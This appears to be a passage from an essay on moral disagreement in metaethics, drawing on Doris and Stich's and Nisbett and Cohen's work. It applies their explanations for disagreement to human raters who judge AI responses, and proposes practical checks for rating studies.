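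Doris and Stich (2005), in *As a Matter of Fact*, had already made a similar argument from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on attitudes to violence in the United States. Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. In some letters, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, and in others he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Southern employers responded more sympathetically than northern ones to the killing, but not to the theft.

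Doris and Stich then considered whether realists could explain this difference away. They saw no sign of partiality, since southerners would probably apply the same standard to anyone in the applicant's position. Factual error seemed unlikely too, because both groups would presumably agree that the man had insulted the applicant. And they knew of no evidence that southerners reasoned worse. They tentatively concluded that the disagreement might well persist under ideal conditions, but did not claim to have refuted realism.

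Fitzpatrick responds on behalf of realists that these studies recorded quick intuitions, which people mostly absorb from their culture without noticing. Many realists think that people discover moral facts through reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting particular judgments, general principles and other beliefs until they fit together. Intuitions are where this process starts, so Fitzpatrick argues that the studies don't really test whether people's views would converge by the end of it.

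This response would be too convenient if it let realists dismiss any disagreement by saying that people hadn't reflected enough. Stephen Stich also argues that people who start with different intuitions will probably end with different views, however carefully they reflect. Fitzpatrick thinks nobody can settle this until philosophers describe the method more precisely. He accepts that the same point applies to agreement, which may come from a shared culture instead of successful inquiry.

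### Applying the explanations to raters

Ratings are even closer to quick intuitions than most moral opinions are. The median crowdworker in *MetaHarm*, for example, spent 44 seconds on each video. Disagreement between such raters says little about what they would think after careful reflection, but a researcher can test small versions of the defusing explanations:

| Explanation | How it could divide raters on the tobacco plan | Check |
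|---|---|---|
| Different circumstances | One imagines a country that bans tobacco advertising, and another imagines one that allows it | Name the country |
| Factual error | One underestimates how addictive cigarettes are | Give all raters the same facts |
| Partiality | One works for a tobacco company | Ask about personal interests, and recalculate agreement without those raters |
| Little reflection | One answers after reading only the first line | Have raters read arguments on both sides, wait, and rate again |
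| No definite answer | Both see good reasons for either verdict | Offer "cannot tell" |

Philosophers disagree about how much some of these checks would achieve. Doris and Stich quote the realist Richard Boyd, who holds that agreement on non-moral issues would remove almost all ordinary moral disagreement. Smyth (2021) argues that ignorance of non-moral facts almost never explains the moral diversity that should worry realists. A rating study can show whether a page of facts brings a particular group of raters closer together, though it can't settle the philosophers' dispute.

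The researcher should run the same checks for adherence, since raters can also misread facts or answer too quickly when judging whether a response did what the user asked. Running the checks only for ethics would give those raters extra help. Suppose matched raters agree 86% of the time on adherence and 80% on ethics. If information and time to reflect raise these figures to 88% and 86%, the gap falls from 6 points to 2, so most of the original gap came from things a developer could improve. Raters should give their second verdicts privately, because people who discuss a case may agree just to end the argument.

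According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser raise another objection to the North–South example, arguing that northerners and southerners may differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence after an insult. They find better evidence of moral disagreement in a study of Maya communities in Mexico. Rural participants did not judge harmful actions worse than failures to act that caused the same harm, but nearby urban participants did. Raters can differ in either way, but a clearer threshold would help only when they differ in how strongly they disapprove.

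The checks also involve moral assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that philosophers disagree about what counts as a shortcoming. Many treat the influence of emotion as a distortion, while others think emotions can help people notice what matters. A researcher who tells ethics raters to set their feelings aside may therefore be removing an error or part of their moral judgment.

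A developer has to decide how a system will behave before anyone knows which disagreements are fundamental. If better information leads raters to agree, the developer can provide it. If raters still disagree after all these checks, the developer has to choose between their views or, as Gabriel recommends, look for principles that both sides could accept as fair.
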